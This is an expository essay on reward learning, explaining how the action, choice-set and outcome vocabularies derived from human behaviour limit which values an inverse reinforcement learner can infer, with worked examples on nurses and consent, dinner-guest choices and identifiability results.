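# How the vocabulary used to describe actions limits which values a learner can infer

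## The three jobs of a vocabulary, and the two claims about it

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program estimates what people want from what they do. The field exists because people find it hard to write down what they want. A programmer can give a chess program its whole objective (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat from earlier work. Human behaviour, however, is plentiful and gives evidence of what people care about.

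To use that evidence, a program needs a list of the actions that exist, a list of the alternatives a person had, and a list of the features of the world that could matter to someone. Each of these lists is a vocabulary. Designers write some vocabularies by hand and build others from recordings of human behaviour. There are two claims about vocabularies built from behaviour. The first is that they keep a system close to conduct people already accept, and the second is that they make some human values impossible to express.

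### From behaviour to a reward function

Suppose a household robot has to carry coffee from the kitchen to a desk in the next room, and a pale rug lies on the straight line between them. The owner shows the robot the task by carrying the cup around the rug herself. The recording of her walk, a sequence of situations with the action she took in each, is called a demonstration. The path itself is called a trajectory. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. A reward function gives each action or outcome a number for how much someone values it. Here it might give ten for coffee on the desk, minus five for a stain on the rug, and a small negative number for every second that passes.

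The robot could copy the owner's policy, which is called imitation learning. That works while the room stays the same. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead looks for a reward function that would make her walk a good choice, so the robot can plan its own route in rooms where she never gave a demonstration. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, covering trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Learning from comparisons needs no demonstration, because the owner watches two routes and picks the one she prefers.

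Behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. Rawat and Rust give a trivial example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that a person chooses it. This reward reproduces her behaviour perfectly, but in general it is not her actual reward. The difference appears when the environment changes. A high reward for "turn left at the sofa" may fit every walk recorded before the sofa is moved, but not her walks afterwards.

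### The Boltzmann-rational model

Getting from a choice back to a reward takes an assumption about how people choose. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes the Boltzmann-rational model as the default in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to maximise a reward. In the general form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use for many kinds of human feedback, the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from a choice set C is

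P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity she always takes the best option (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). Pitis points out that doubling every reward while halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so her choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, not β itself.

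The denominator covers the listed alternatives, so what the learner can infer from a choice depends on which alternatives it treats the person as having rejected. Suppose the learner starts out giving equal probability to two hypotheses about the owner. Either she is protecting the rug (reward 1 for going round, 0 for going across) or she is in a hurry (0 for going round, 1 for going across). With β set to 1 and both routes on the list, her walk around the rug has probability 0.73 under the rug hypothesis and 0.27 under the hurry hypothesis, so the learner becomes 73 percent confident that she cares about the rug. If the list contains only the route around, the numerator equals the denominator and the walk has probability 1 under either hypothesis. The learner's beliefs then don't change, even though the owner did the same thing.

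### Three lists, three jobs

People often speak of a system's "action space" as though one list served every purpose. There are three.

The action vocabulary is the set of actions, or action descriptions, the system can choose from, and it limits what the system does. The choice set is the set of options the learner assumes a person was choosing from when she acted or gave feedback. It determines which options the learner treats her as having rejected. The outcome vocabulary is the set of features or concepts designers use to write the reward function, and it limits what the reward can depend on.

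Jeon and colleagues give an example in which all three differ. A robot in a small grid world is crossing a rug, and a person presses its off switch. The robot's options are moves through the grid, while the person can only press the switch or do nothing. The reward function has three weights, for avoiding the rug, for not getting it dirty and for reaching the goal. To learn from the button press, the robot needs a way to translate the person's options into trajectories, which Jeon and colleagues call a grounding function. It maps doing nothing to the route the robot was about to complete, and pressing the switch to the route so far followed by standing still until time runs out. The learner can then treat the press as a choice between two trajectories and adjust the three weights to fit.

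A designer can change one of these lists without changing the others. For example, the person at the switch still has two options if the robot gets a reverse gear, and adding a fourth weight, for noise, gives neither of them a new action.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) explicitly distinguish the choice set a robot assumes for a person from the robot's own action space, and they show that errors in the assumed choice set can distort the values the robot infers. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe the same gap in data such as videos and books, where most of what people do is something a software agent would never do.

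### Building the lists from behaviour

Anyone building a vocabulary from recordings must first decide what counts as an action. This is easy for a driver parking a car, because a computer can log the steering and braking. It is harder for a video of two pilots. Steinhardt and Evans imagine that one of the pilots is attacked and hits back by reflex. It is unclear whether the blow is an action that reveals what he values. Any off-the-shelf program for recognising actions has an answer built in, and the learner cannot check that answer because it never observes what went on in the pilot's mind.

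The usual difficulty in robotics is that movement is continuous, since a joint can turn by any amount, while many current models work with a finite set of symbols. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) solves this with k-means clustering, which places a fixed number of centres among the recorded actions. Each action is then represented by the label of its nearest centre plus a continuous correction. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021) makes the list of actions depend on the situation. A network learns from the demonstrations to propose K candidate actions for each state, and the robot then learns by trial and error, choosing only among those K.

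A vocabulary can also be built by counting. *Subwords as Skills* (2023) does this with byte-pair encoding, a method first used for file compression and now used to build the text vocabularies of language models. The procedure finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring actions in the demonstrations, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a single item, and replaces every occurrence of the pair with that item. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the designer wants. If "lift the cup, turn left" is common enough in the owner's recordings, it becomes one skill.

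Outcome vocabularies can come from people too. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person teaches the robot one feature at a time by showing it partial movements along which that feature steadily rises or falls. To teach "distance from the rug", the owner might move the cup from the middle of the rug outwards. *SparseRM* (2025) takes its features from inside a language model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that redescribes the model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. It then selects the features relevant to people's preferences and trains a small reward model on them.

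Choice sets rarely get this much attention. When a person compares two options, the choice set is the pair on the screen. For a demonstration, designers commonly assume it is every trajectory the person could have produced. Nobody observes that set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that designers may get it wrong.

### Merging, omission and duplication

A vocabulary can misdescribe the options in three ways.

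Merging gives two different actions the same description. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) describes this formally for robots that learn by imitation. A quantizer q maps every possible action u to one member q(u) of a finite set of representative actions, so two actions u and v merge when q(u) = q(v). The trained robot carries out the representative, whatever the expert did, and collecting more demonstrations does not remove the mismatch. The quantizer determines how large the mismatch can get. With binning, which divides the range of each movement into intervals, every action lies within a fixed distance of its representative. A learned quantizer only has to keep that distance small on average along the expert's own trajectories, so an action the expert rarely takes can be far from its representative without much effect on the average.

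Omission leaves an action or a feature undescribed, and its effect depends on which list the item is missing from. If "wait" is missing from the robot's action vocabulary, the robot cannot wait at the door while a child runs past. If "leave the coffee in the kitchen" is missing from the choice set, the owner's walk is no evidence that she preferred delivering the coffee to leaving it. If noise is missing from the outcome vocabulary, no amount of feedback will produce a reward function that includes noise.

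Duplication means listing what is effectively one option several times. It matters because every entry adds a term to the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) starts with two equally good routes around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes on the right, nearly identical to the first, lowers the prediction for the left route to 0.25. People's choices shifted much less in an online study by Bobu and colleagues. When participants saw one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. When they saw three on the right, 41 percent went left, where the Boltzmann model predicted 23 percent. Duplication affects the model's predictions for text in the same way. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase one another.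 The ten share about 91 percent of the probability, and the one that differs gets about 9 percent.

### The two claims

Both claims start from the fact that a list built from behaviour leaves things out. Both could be true of the same system, because the safety claim is mainly about the action vocabulary and the blind-spot claim is mainly about what a learner can infer and value.

The safety claim responds to an old worry about optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers (agents that sample from the better part of a range of acceptable actions instead of taking the single best action), gives the example of a program that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. Its objective leaves out something the operators care about. If objectives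 will always be incomplete, a restricted list of actions might make up for it:

1. What people do in the recorded demonstrations is mostly acceptable, and disastrous actions are rare or absent.
2. A vocabulary built from those demonstrations contains little besides what people did.
3. The system can act only through that vocabulary.
4. So the system cannot do much worse than the people it learned from, even if its reward function is wrong.

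The first premise is weaker than it may seem. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which goes on to criticise this kind of safeguard, the demonstrators need to be trustworthy only in avoiding the particular bad outcomes that worry the designers. The paper also describes a softer version of the third premise, which replaces the closed list with a penalty for straying from a base policy, a familiar and usually human-like way of acting. The penalty is steep for any action that the system makes likely and the base policy makes very unlikely, so very bad outcomes that are improbable under the base policy should stay improbable. However, the system loses the best policies along with the catastrophic ones. Support constraints, which confine a learned policy to actions found in the data, are closer to the closed list.

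The blind-spot claim runs as follows:

1. A learner can value only the distinctions that its vocabulary makes.
2. A vocabulary built from behaviour makes only the distinctions that show in the behaviour.
3. People care about some distinctions that their behaviour does not show.
4. So the learner misses some of what people value, or mistakes it for something else.

For the outcome vocabulary, the first premise is true almost by definition. If two outcomes have the same features, every reward function written in those features gives them the same number.

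Several arguments support the third premise. Some concern what gets recorded, as when Steinhardt and Evans observe that preferences about physical activities are hard to learn from what people do on a computer, and that many people hardly use one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that bare preferences fail to capture the content of human values. One person may walk around a rug out of respect for the grandmother who wove it and another because he hates cleaning, but the recordings of them would be identical.

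A learner can infer mistaken values as well as miss some, because it has to explain behaviour with whatever features it has. According to *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023), the person acts on her own representation of the situation, but the robot interprets her as if she were using the robot's. Where the two differ, the robot may recover the wrong reward function. Suppose the owner goes around the rug because the boards under it creak and a child is asleep next door. The robot's only features are the rug, dirt and the goal, so it has to attribute her detour to one of them, and it may settle on dirt. If its wheels had just been cleaned, it would then take the short way across the rug and wake the child.

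## Which preferences a vocabulary can and cannot express

Suppose a vocabulary gives two actions u and v the same description, so that q(u) = q(v), where q(a) is the description of action a. Any reward function based only on these descriptions has the form r(a) = w(q(a)), where w assigns a number to each description, so it must give u and v the same reward. Data can help the learner choose between candidates for w, but no amount of data will lead it to prefer one action to the other.

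Giving u and v separate numbers in the reward function also fails if behaviour is still recorded in the coarser vocabulary, because the records then contain no evidence about how the two numbers differ.

### Nurses, pills and consent

Suppose the nurses on a ward respond to a patient's pain in one of three ways: they ask and then give a pill, give it without asking, or wait. A learner considers two hypotheses, that the nurses value patients' consent and that they do not, and each predicts how often each action occurs.

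| What the log records | If consent is valued | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then give | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Give without asking | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Give pill" (both kinds of giving merged) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The learner observes ten nurses ask and then give. Each observation multiplies the odds that the nurses value consent by 0.8/0.45, or about 1.78, so ten multiply them by about 315. A learner that started with even odds now assigns a probability of 99.7 percent to the nurses valuing consent.

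If the log records both kinds of giving as "give pill", each hypothesis predicts that entry with probability 0.9, so the ratio stays at 1 however many observations there are. On another ward, where ten nurses in a row gave the pill without asking, a full record would count against consent by about 3.4 million to 1, but the merged log has the same ten lines as the first ward's.

The two totals are equal in this example, but they need not be. In the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 and a reward of 0 for waiting, nurses who don't care about consent have a reward of about 1.5 for either way of giving the pill. If caring about consent only lowered the reward for not asking, from 1.5 to 0, the total for "give pill" would fall from 0.9 to about 0.85, and a long log could detect that. But the log would still be evidence only about the total. A total of 0.9 implies that exp(r(ask)) + exp(r(don't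 ask)) = 9, but not how the 9 divides. It could be 8 + 1 if the nurses value consent, 4.5 + 4.5 if they don't care about it, or 1 + 8 if they would rather not ask. A learner that favours one of these splits does so because of its prior beliefs.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give the general result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a source of data as a function f that takes the true reward function and returns everything the learner could ever observe. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish the reward functions R₁ and R₂. A reward function is identifiable from a source if no other reward function produces the same data, and partially identifiable if the source only narrows it down to a group. They prove that anything computed from the data leaves at least as much ambiguity as the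 data itself. The merged log is computed from the full record by replacing two labels with one, and here it leaves more ambiguity. Nothing computed from the merged log can restore the lost distinction, but another source can, such as an audio recording of the ward. Skalse and colleagues also show that if two sources each rule out reward functions that the other leaves open, they leave less ambiguity together than either does alone.

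Logs merge situations as well as actions. Suppose the nurses always ask, nine patients in ten say yes, and the nurses give the pill to exactly those patients. A log without the patients' answers shows the nurses giving the pill 90 percent of the time and waiting 10 percent. A learner using the Boltzmann model would infer that the nurses prefer giving the pill and mistakenly wait one time in ten, even though they made no mistakes. A robot that maximised the learned reward would give the pill to everyone, including the patients who refused.

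*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) contains a starker case. At each step, an agent is in one of two equally likely situations that require different actions, but it cannot tell them apart. Even if it can randomize its actions and remember its whole history, it chooses correctly exactly half the time. Its chance of reaching the rewarding state at each step is half what it would be if it could tell the situations apart.

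### What comparisons determine

A person who compares two options sees them directly, so a coarse log doesn't restrict the comparison, but the features that describe the options to the learner still limit which preferences it can infer. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses a linear reward, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of d feature values for action a in situation s, and θ is a list of d weights that the learner must estimate. For language models, φ is usually computed by the model itself with its last layer removed.

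For a choice between two actions a₁ and a₀, with β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

P(a₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · x)), where x = φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀).

The weights affect her choice only through θ · x. If a direction v satisfies v · x = 0 for every comparison in the data, adding any multiple of v to θ does not change any predicted probability. Comparisons therefore determine the weights only along the differences between the options people compared.

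Suppose there are two features, whether the nurse asked and whether relief came within the hour. A reviewer compares a quick nurse with a slow one, both of whom asked. Their features are (1, 1) and (1, 0), the same numbers as in an example by Zhu and colleagues, so the difference is (0, 1). A thousand such comparisons would give a good estimate of the weight on speed but no information about the weight on asking, which could be 10, 0 or −10. If asking is not a feature, two equally quick nurses have identical features even when only one of them asked, and the model gives each a probability of one half of being chosen, whatever the weights are. Even if the reviewer made a thousand such comparisons and always picked the nurse who asked, the model would have to treat those choices as chance.

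Zhu and colleagues also bound the error for a finite amount of data. Let Σ be the average of x xᵀ over the n comparisons, which is the covariance matrix of the feature differences. Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the weights that make the observed choices most probable, and let θ* be the true weights. Then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

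C is a constant, and B is the assumed maximum length of the weight vector. γ equals 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), where L is the maximum length of a feature vector. γ becomes very small when rewards can differ a lot, because people then pick the better option nearly every time and their choices give little information about how much better it is.

For an error v, the square of the norm on the left is vᵀ(Σ + λI)v, which equals the average of (v · x)² over the comparisons plus λ|v|². Apart from the small λ term, this measures the estimate's error on the pairs that people compared. Along a direction that no comparison covers, only λ|v|² remains. Dividing both sides of the bound by √λ then gives |v| ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (λγ²n) + B² ), which never falls below C · B however large n becomes. The analysis already assumed that the weight vector has length at most B, so the data add nothing in that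 direction.

The same thing happens when each option has its own weight instead of shared features. Suppose reviewers compare painkiller A with B, and C with D, but never a drug from one pair with a drug from the other. Zhu and colleagues note that if lines drawn between compared options connect all the options, the comparisons determine every weight up to a shared constant. Here the lines form two separate pieces, so the learner can infer that A beats B and that C beats D, but not whether A beats D.

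Thin coverage also affects which actions a system chooses. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which a system that chooses the action with the highest reward under the maximum likelihood estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has. A pessimistic version scores each policy by the lowest value it could have under any weights consistent with the data, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. It avoids options whose value depends on the missing weights, though it doesn't learn what those weights are.

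Zhu and colleagues also suggest that a designer choose the next comparison to cover the direction with the least data. This works for a listed feature that happened never to vary, such as asking in the reviewer's comparisons, but not for an unlisted feature, because no pair of options differs along it.

Feedback may not reflect a feature, even one that is on the list and varies, if the person judging cannot see it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recount an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes believed that the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré therefore distinguish the features a trajectory has from the features a person believes it has when she sees a recording. She cares about the actual features,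 but her feedback depends on her beliefs about them.

They calculate exactly how much ambiguity this leaves. Some changes to the feature weights would leave all of her feedback the same, and the ambiguity is the set of effects these changes have on the value of the trajectories that can really occur. It disappears if the true feature vector of every possible trajectory is a weighted sum of the feature vectors she attributes to the recordings. For example, reviewers might watch the nurses on silent video and assume that nobody asked. If the features are relief and asking, the reviewers attribute only the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 0) to the recordings. No weighted sum of these gives (1, 1), the vector of a nurse who asked and brought relief, so the weight on asking stays unknown. It would also stay unknown if no nurse could ever ask, but then it wouldn't affect the value of anything that could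 happen.

This result assumes that the learner knows what the person believes on seeing each recording. Lang and Forré consider that unrealistic because nobody has an explicit list of the features people use. They show that a richer model of the person's features can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can. They also point out that a vocabulary with a single feature, "goodness", can express any preference. But to use it, the designer would have to know how much goodness each trajectory contains, which is what the learner was supposed to find out.

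### Outcomes that nobody demonstrates

Omission leaves the learner with no observations of the omitted action. Suppose the hospital is about to introduce a nasal spray that no nurse has ever used. If the reward function has a separate number for the spray, and the learner's beliefs about that number are independent of its other beliefs, the spray keeps the value it had under the prior, which is what the learner believed before it saw any data. If the reward is instead a sum over features such as relief and consent, the learner values the spray by generalising from other treatments. It then counts relief from a spray as much as relief from a pill, which is a guess built into the features.

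Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for demonstrations. Even with unlimited trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational person, any reward value for a step she could never reach fits the data equally well. A perfectly rational demonstrator leaves more rewards undetermined, because she also avoids places she could have reached. The learner can infer an upper limit on how good those places are, but little about how bad they are. If it then has to act where the reachable situations are very different, its conclusions about reward there depend mostly on the biases of its algorithm.

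People value many outcomes that they have never had a chance to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had a chance to show it, say by running away from one. He calls the task of predicting such values from the ones people do reveal the value generalization problem. Statistics about other people can solve parts of it, as when Spotify predicts that a listener will enjoy a band they have never heard. This works less well for values that depend on highly personal circumstances, and it fails for outcomes without precedent, such as a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe, because there are no data about them. The problem also grows with the system's abilities, since a program that can influence much of the world must predict how people would value far more outcomes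 than one that only picks the next song.

His remedy is to infer values from other values. People want many things because those things lead to something else they want, and an observer who knows the second can often work out the first. de Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because scorpions are bad for health and the cousin presumably wants to be healthy. The proposed formula for the value of an outcome o is

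V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is the value that o has for its own sake and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. The impact on x is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o does not occur. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and staying well is worth 0, and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. The vaccination is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6. If she were already immune it would be worth nothing. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner might conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and it would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

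The idea is plausible, and people clearly reason this way about one another, although de Font-Reaulx argues from examples and does not test a system. The remedy depends on knowing what people believe as well as what they value, and he leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as with someone who smokes because he thinks it is harmless. The formula also needs an r(o) for anything people value for its own sake. If asking patients mattered only because it catches allergies, a learner could derive its value from the value of avoiding allergic reactions, but it would need another source for that value if patients want nurses to ask regardless of the consequences. Finally, the formula requires an entry for o. When "give pill" covers both ways of giving, it has one set of consequences, averaged over both, and one value.

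### Ambiguity under a complete vocabulary

Even a vocabulary that distinguishes everything does not determine a single reward function. A person's behavior stays the same if we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from situation s to situation s′, where Φ assigns any number to each situation and γ is now the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole trajectory, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting point, so the value of every plan from that point shifts by the same amount. This change to the reward is called potential shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), rewards for actions in situations are identifiable only up to potential shaping, however rich the data.

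A further ambiguity arises if rewards may depend on where an action leads. Suppose a pill works half the time. One reward function gives 10 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, and another gives 5 either way. Both average 5, so they produce the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete description of how a Boltzmann-rational person acts determines her reward function up to exactly these two kinds of change. By contrast, if people compare every possible fragment of a trajectory, including single steps, and choose with Boltzmann noise, unlimited data determine the reward for every step that can happen. The noise helps because how often a person picks the worse fragment shows how close the two are in value, whereas error-free choices would show only which is better.

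In a fixed environment this ambiguity is mostly harmless, because all the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour have the same best policies. By contrast, the reward functions that fit the merged log differ on whether to ask the patient, even on the ward where the data came from. The harmless kind of ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. If a better pill works nine times in ten, giving it is worth 9 under the first reward function but still 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of an action have changed, behaviour from the old environment can leave that action's average reward completely undetermined.

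Allowing fewer reward functions, which in effect means using a smaller vocabulary, can reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this restriction never increases ambiguity and can remove it. If rewards may depend only on the situation and the action, the reward of 10 or 0 is no longer allowed and only the reward of 5 remains. But the restriction helps only if the true reward function is still allowed. If someone cares about relief and not about pills as such, the restriction excludes her true reward function, and the learner will undervalue the better pill.

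The nurses example shows how misleading the result can be. If the vocabulary contains only "give pill" and "wait", and β is 1, a long log precisely determines the difference between their rewards, which is ln 9, or about 2.2. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant, but it leaves out consent. A designer who checks only whether the data identify a single reward function will find that the poorer vocabulary passes more easily.

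All of these results assume that the learner knows how people turn values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their learner knows the environment perfectly and knows what a person would do in every situation, so nothing is merged or omitted. They describe the person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that converts rewards into behaviour and contains all of her biases. The learner has to recover both from the behaviour alone.

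Behavior alone cannot reveal a person's values, because every reward function fits the behavior when paired with some planner. A nurse who always asks for consent may value it and act well on her values. She may also hate consent and always choose the action that serves her values worst. Or she may want nothing and ask out of a habit that doesn't depend on any reward. The Boltzmann formula has a simple version of the same problem, since replacing β with −β and r with −r leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers who require β to be positive are assuming that people tend to choose what they like.

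The usual response in machine learning is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (its Kolmogorov complexity). The nurse who wants nothing is close to the simplest explanation, because a program for her has to specify little beyond the behaviour itself. The program for the nurse who hates consent is only two minus signs longer than the program for the nurse who values it. A realistic account would have to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates, so it would probably be longer than either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that observation cannot supply them.

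There is little doubt about the mathematics, but it is less clear how widely the result applies. The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the result is false in some contrived languages. They argue but do not prove that realistic accounts are complex. In an introduction to a plain-language post by Armstrong, Rohin Shah, a researcher in the field, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods that machine learning uses to favour simple models, though he thinks it suggests that they would fail too.

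One commenter on the post objected that a single ordinary act is enough to rule out the absurd explanations. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, so he evidently didn't want to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that each such example rules out a few reward functions from an enormous number, and that adding enough examples amounts to writing the right reward function by hand. The commenter's inference also depends on the assumption that people usually do what they want. Nearly everyone believes this, and Armstrong and Mindermann take people's frequent agreement in their judgements of one another as a sign that they share assumptions of this kind. A learner with such an assumption built in could reject the explanation that the nurse hates consent, provided its log recorded that she asked for it.

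## How finely options should be told apart

A finer vocabulary can reveal preferences that are hidden when two actions are merged, but there is no finest description to aim for. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who moves his arm up and down, and thereby works a pump, fills the water tank of a house and poisons the people inside, because someone else has contaminated the water. For Anscombe, these are all true descriptions of one action, which can be intentional under one description and not under another. If he doesn't know about the poison, he fills the tank intentionally but doesn't poison anyone intentionally. A learner whose log described his action only as "poisoned the household" would wrongly infer that he valued poisoning people, even though the description is true.

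An action also has endlessly many true descriptions. The man pumps on a Tuesday, in boots, and his arm casts a shadow on the garden. A designer has to decide which of these details should distinguish separate options.

### The last apple

A dinner guest would like an apple. When two are left in the bowl she takes one, but when only that same apple is left she takes nothing, out of politeness. The economist Amartya Sen used such cases to argue against a common test of rational choice called contraction consistency, which says that someone who picks an option from a long menu should still pick it from any shorter menu that includes it. The guest fails this test without being irrational. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

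A person can also learn something from the menu itself. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses another of Sen's examples, in which a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same in both cases, but she learns something about him from the offer of cocaine.

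Suppose the guest comes to a hundred dinners, with one apple left at fifty of them and two at the rest. She takes an apple when there are two and takes nothing when there is only one. If the vocabulary has only "take an apple" and "take nothing", the log contains fifty of each. The Boltzmann model then fits best when both actions have the same reward, which gives every choice a probability of 0.5. The learner cannot tell whether she is indifferent to apples or chooses at random, when in fact she likes apples and chooses consistently. Splitting "take an apple" into "take the last apple" and "take an apple and leave another" makes all hundred choices predictable.

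### When redescription explains everything

Splitting an entry makes the guest's choices consistent, and it can do the same for anyone's. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences run in a circle, so no reward function over the three options fits them. But Maurice could explain that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out how dividing "stay at home" in two turns the circle into a ranking. Staying at home instead of going to Rome comes first, then going to Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home instead of mountaineering.

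Broome worried that this trick always works. If the name of each option includes the menu it came from, any behaviour becomes consistent, because a reward function can give 1 to every option-menu pair that was chosen and 0 to every pair that was rejected. Three options make nine such pairs, and ten make 5,110. No two menus share a pair, so a choice from one menu is no evidence about any other. The learner could fit the whole record perfectly and still be unable to predict what the guest will do when offered a bowl of pears, since any rewards for the new menu fit the record equally well.

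Broome replied that two outcomes should have separate descriptions when their differences make it rational to prefer one to the other, and should share a description otherwise. Leaving an apple for someone else is a reason for a preference, so the guest's two ways of taking an apple get separate descriptions. Taking an apple on a Tuesday or on a Wednesday gets the same description. Broome also considered a second version, in which the descriptions stay separate but a person must be indifferent between the outcomes if nothing makes a preference rational. In reward learning, the first version would give such outcomes one shared entry, and the second would give them two entries with the same reward. In a related debate, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz leans towards a remedy of the second kind. He would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put the constraints on the utility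 function, which is the economists' counterpart of a reward function.

Broome's criterion is difficult for a learner to use because it presupposes the values the learner is trying to find. A designer who has never heard of the custom about last apples would see no reason to split the entry, and the guest's politeness would look like noise again. Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" could mean two things here. If it only means that a preference coheres with the person's other preferences and beliefs, nearly any difference qualifies. If it means that the preference is itself justified, someone has to judge whether politeness is appropriate at this dinner, and perhaps whether the custom is good.

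The philosopher James Dreier objected that someone may not describe her own choices in the way that makes them look rational. Maurice, for example, may not have noticed that his preferences are circular. On Dreier's approach, two outcomes count as different if the person actually has a preference between them. The learner is still trying to find out those preferences, but it could ask the person. Baccelli and Mongin think asking can work in simple cases like Sen's, but they doubt that it works for gambles in which people anticipate regret.

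Watching Maurice cannot replace asking him. To check his story, Dreier would have him compare mountaineering with staying at home when the alternative to staying is Rome. Nobody can offer him that choice, because offering mountaineering makes it the alternative. Mamou adds that his answer would not settle which entry to split. Someone else might have the same circle of preferences because Rome makes her homesick whenever she knows she could have stayed at home, and then the entry to split would be "go to Rome".

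Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescription often saves consistency only trivially, because the menus no longer have any options in common. For a learner, that amounts to failing to generalise. In another of Sen's examples, someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Describing one of her choices as "the medium slice when there were three" predicts none of the others, whereas "the second-largest slice" fits them all and also predicts what she will take from a plate of five. A more practical standard could therefore be for a designer to add a distinction only if it improves predictions for menus the learner has not seen.

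This standard doesn't require a prior view of what is reasonable, but it identifies only distinctions that affect conduct. It also doesn't show whether she values the rule or fears her host. Bossert and Suzumura, whose theory Baccelli and Mongin examine, at least separate the rule from the taste for cake. In their account, a norm forbids some of the options on each menu, and the person chooses from the rest.

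### Red buses and blue buses

Too many entries can distort the inferred values even when the learner generalises well. Suppose half the travellers in a town drive and half take the bus, and all the buses are red. The bus company then paints half of them blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the travellers still drive, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue one. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann model implies

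P(car) / P(red bus) = exp(r(car) − r(red bus)) = 0.5 / 0.25 = 2,

so the learner puts the car's reward ln 2, or about 0.69, above that of each bus. Before the repainting it would have put the difference at zero. With ten equally popular colours it would be ln 10, or about 2.3. If the company then withdrew the blue buses, the learner would predict that two thirds of travellers would drive, although half would.

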